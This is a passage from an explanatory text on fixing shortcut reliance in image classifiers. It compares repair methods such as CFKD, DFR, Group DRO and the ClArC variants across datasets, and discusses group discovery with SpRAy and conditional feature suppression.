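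With CFKD, the teacher doesn't need to name or locate the shortcut, and nobody has to sort the original pictures into groups. CFKD can even work when the data contain no collapsed lungs without a drain, whereas DFR can't. But the generator has to produce convincing pictures, and the teacher has to be able to judge them.

### Comparing the repairs on scarce data

Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study compared CFKD with four other repairs under difficult conditions. Besides the follicles, they used four datasets with known shortcuts:

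- computer-generated pictures in which the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the shortcut
- faces to classify as smiling or not, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut
- faces to classify as blond or not, with gender as the shortcut
- tissue slides to classify as cancerous or healthy, with the colour cast of two hospitals as the shortcut

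The watermark was in the same corner of every face, so what mattered was how opaque it was, not whether it was there.

Each of these four datasets had 800 training pictures and 200 for choosing settings. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of pictures, so each of the two rare groups had 8 training pictures and 2 for choosing settings. The asymmetric version had one rare group. The two versions of the four datasets, plus the follicles, which the researchers used unchanged, made nine test cases.

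The study included DFR and P-ClArC, here with some retraining. A third method, RR-ClArC, penalises the score's sensitivity to the shortcut's direction, much as a heat-map penalty does for pixels. The fourth, Group DRO, trains the whole network while giving more weight to the groups on which it does worst. All four need group labels, and in the first comparison the researchers supplied the correct ones. These are the average accuracies over the four groups in six of the nine cases, in per cent:

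| Task and shortcut | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile, watermark opacity | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer, colour cast | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, colour cast (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
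| Growing follicle, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. It had advantages, though. Bender helped to develop it, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for an expert. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures per dataset, because each of 1,000 pictures was edited four times. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures, and its inventors recommend using pictures that the network hasn't seen before.

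A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right. On the squares, DFR raised accuracy by only one point, although it had perfect group labels and the researchers knew that the network relied on background brightness. The network had already memorised the 32 pictures used for the repair, so it made almost no errors to learn from. An auditor who didn't know the shortcut might have concluded that the diagnosis was wrong.

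Like DFR, CFKD retrained only the last layer, but it reached 94.5%. The network must therefore have encoded the square's brightness well enough to use it, and DFR's main problem was probably its training pictures. This weighs against another suggestion by Delzer and Bender, that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct a simple feature such as brightness.

CFKD failed on the asymmetric tissue slides, where average accuracy didn't change and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. The generated slides looked plausible to the researchers, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the tissue was realistic. They couldn't find the cause, which could have been the generator, the teacher or something else.

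Chance also affected the results. When only two pictures from a rare group are used to choose settings, a poor repair can look perfect. Even on the follicles, where the rare groups were larger, the version of P-ClArC that looked best on the pictures used to choose settings scored 76.6% on the test pictures, while another version would have scored 81.1%.

### Finding the groups

Developers rarely have correct group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps. SpRAy can use the heat inside the network instead of the heat on the pixels, which should help it separate features that overlap in the picture.

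SpRAy found the groups almost perfectly for background brightness. For the watermark, it put 30 unsmiling faces in the rare group with an opaque mark, but only 20% belonged there. It found no usable groups for gender, which involves features across the face, such as the jaw, eyebrows, hair and make-up. It often grouped those faces by background colour instead. On the symmetric tissue slides, SpRAy picked up a black bar in a few pictures instead of the colour cast.

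The bar and the background colour may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check this. They also had to draw most of the groups by hand, since automatic clustering almost never gave usable ones. The rare groups were small, which made the task harder, so SpRAy might do better with more data.

A repair that relies on poor labels can make a classifier less accurate. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC reduced average accuracy on the follicles from the original network's 72.5% to 68.8%. RR-ClArC's results also varied widely when the labels were nearly perfect, so the labels weren't the only problem.

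### Removing a feature that another class needs

Removing a feature from every input can do harm even when the feature was correctly identified. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hurdles, which a network may treat as a sign of a horse. Hurdles are often striped, so suppressing their direction can also suppress stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. The channel that responded to both watermarks and pumas' whiskers poses the same problem.

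Le and colleagues measured this kind of damage when they removed connections that encoded the calibration patch in their skin-cancer network. Accuracy on malignant lesions became similar with and without a patch, as they had hoped. But accuracy on those without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so the removed connections had apparently carried some evidence of cancer too.

A feature's direction is harder to isolate when the feature covers something else in the picture. Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to computer-generated birds, and in some pictures the box covered much of the beak. The difference between the versions with and without the box then includes the missing beak as well as the box. Using many pairs of pictures reduces this problem. The team compared estimated directions with the actual change in activations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With paired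 pictures, the difference of means scored 0.82 and a linear classifier scored 0.10. With ordinary pictures from the dataset, which are all that most auditors have, the scores were 0.56 and 0.04.

The proposed remedy is to suppress a feature only under certain conditions. The network first classifies the picture as usual. If it predicts "horse" and a detector finds a hurdle, the program suppresses the hurdle direction and reruns the later layers. If it predicts "zebra", the program does not suppress the stripes. In tests on the generated birds and on skin lesions, this did less harm to the network's other abilities while keeping its reliance on the artefacts low.

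The developer now has to know which feature to suppress, how to detect it, and for which classes it is a shortcut. The program can also make the wrong correction if the network's first answer is wrong. If the network classifies a zebra as a horse and the detector identifies its stripes as a hurdle, the program will remove the evidence that could have corrected the classification.
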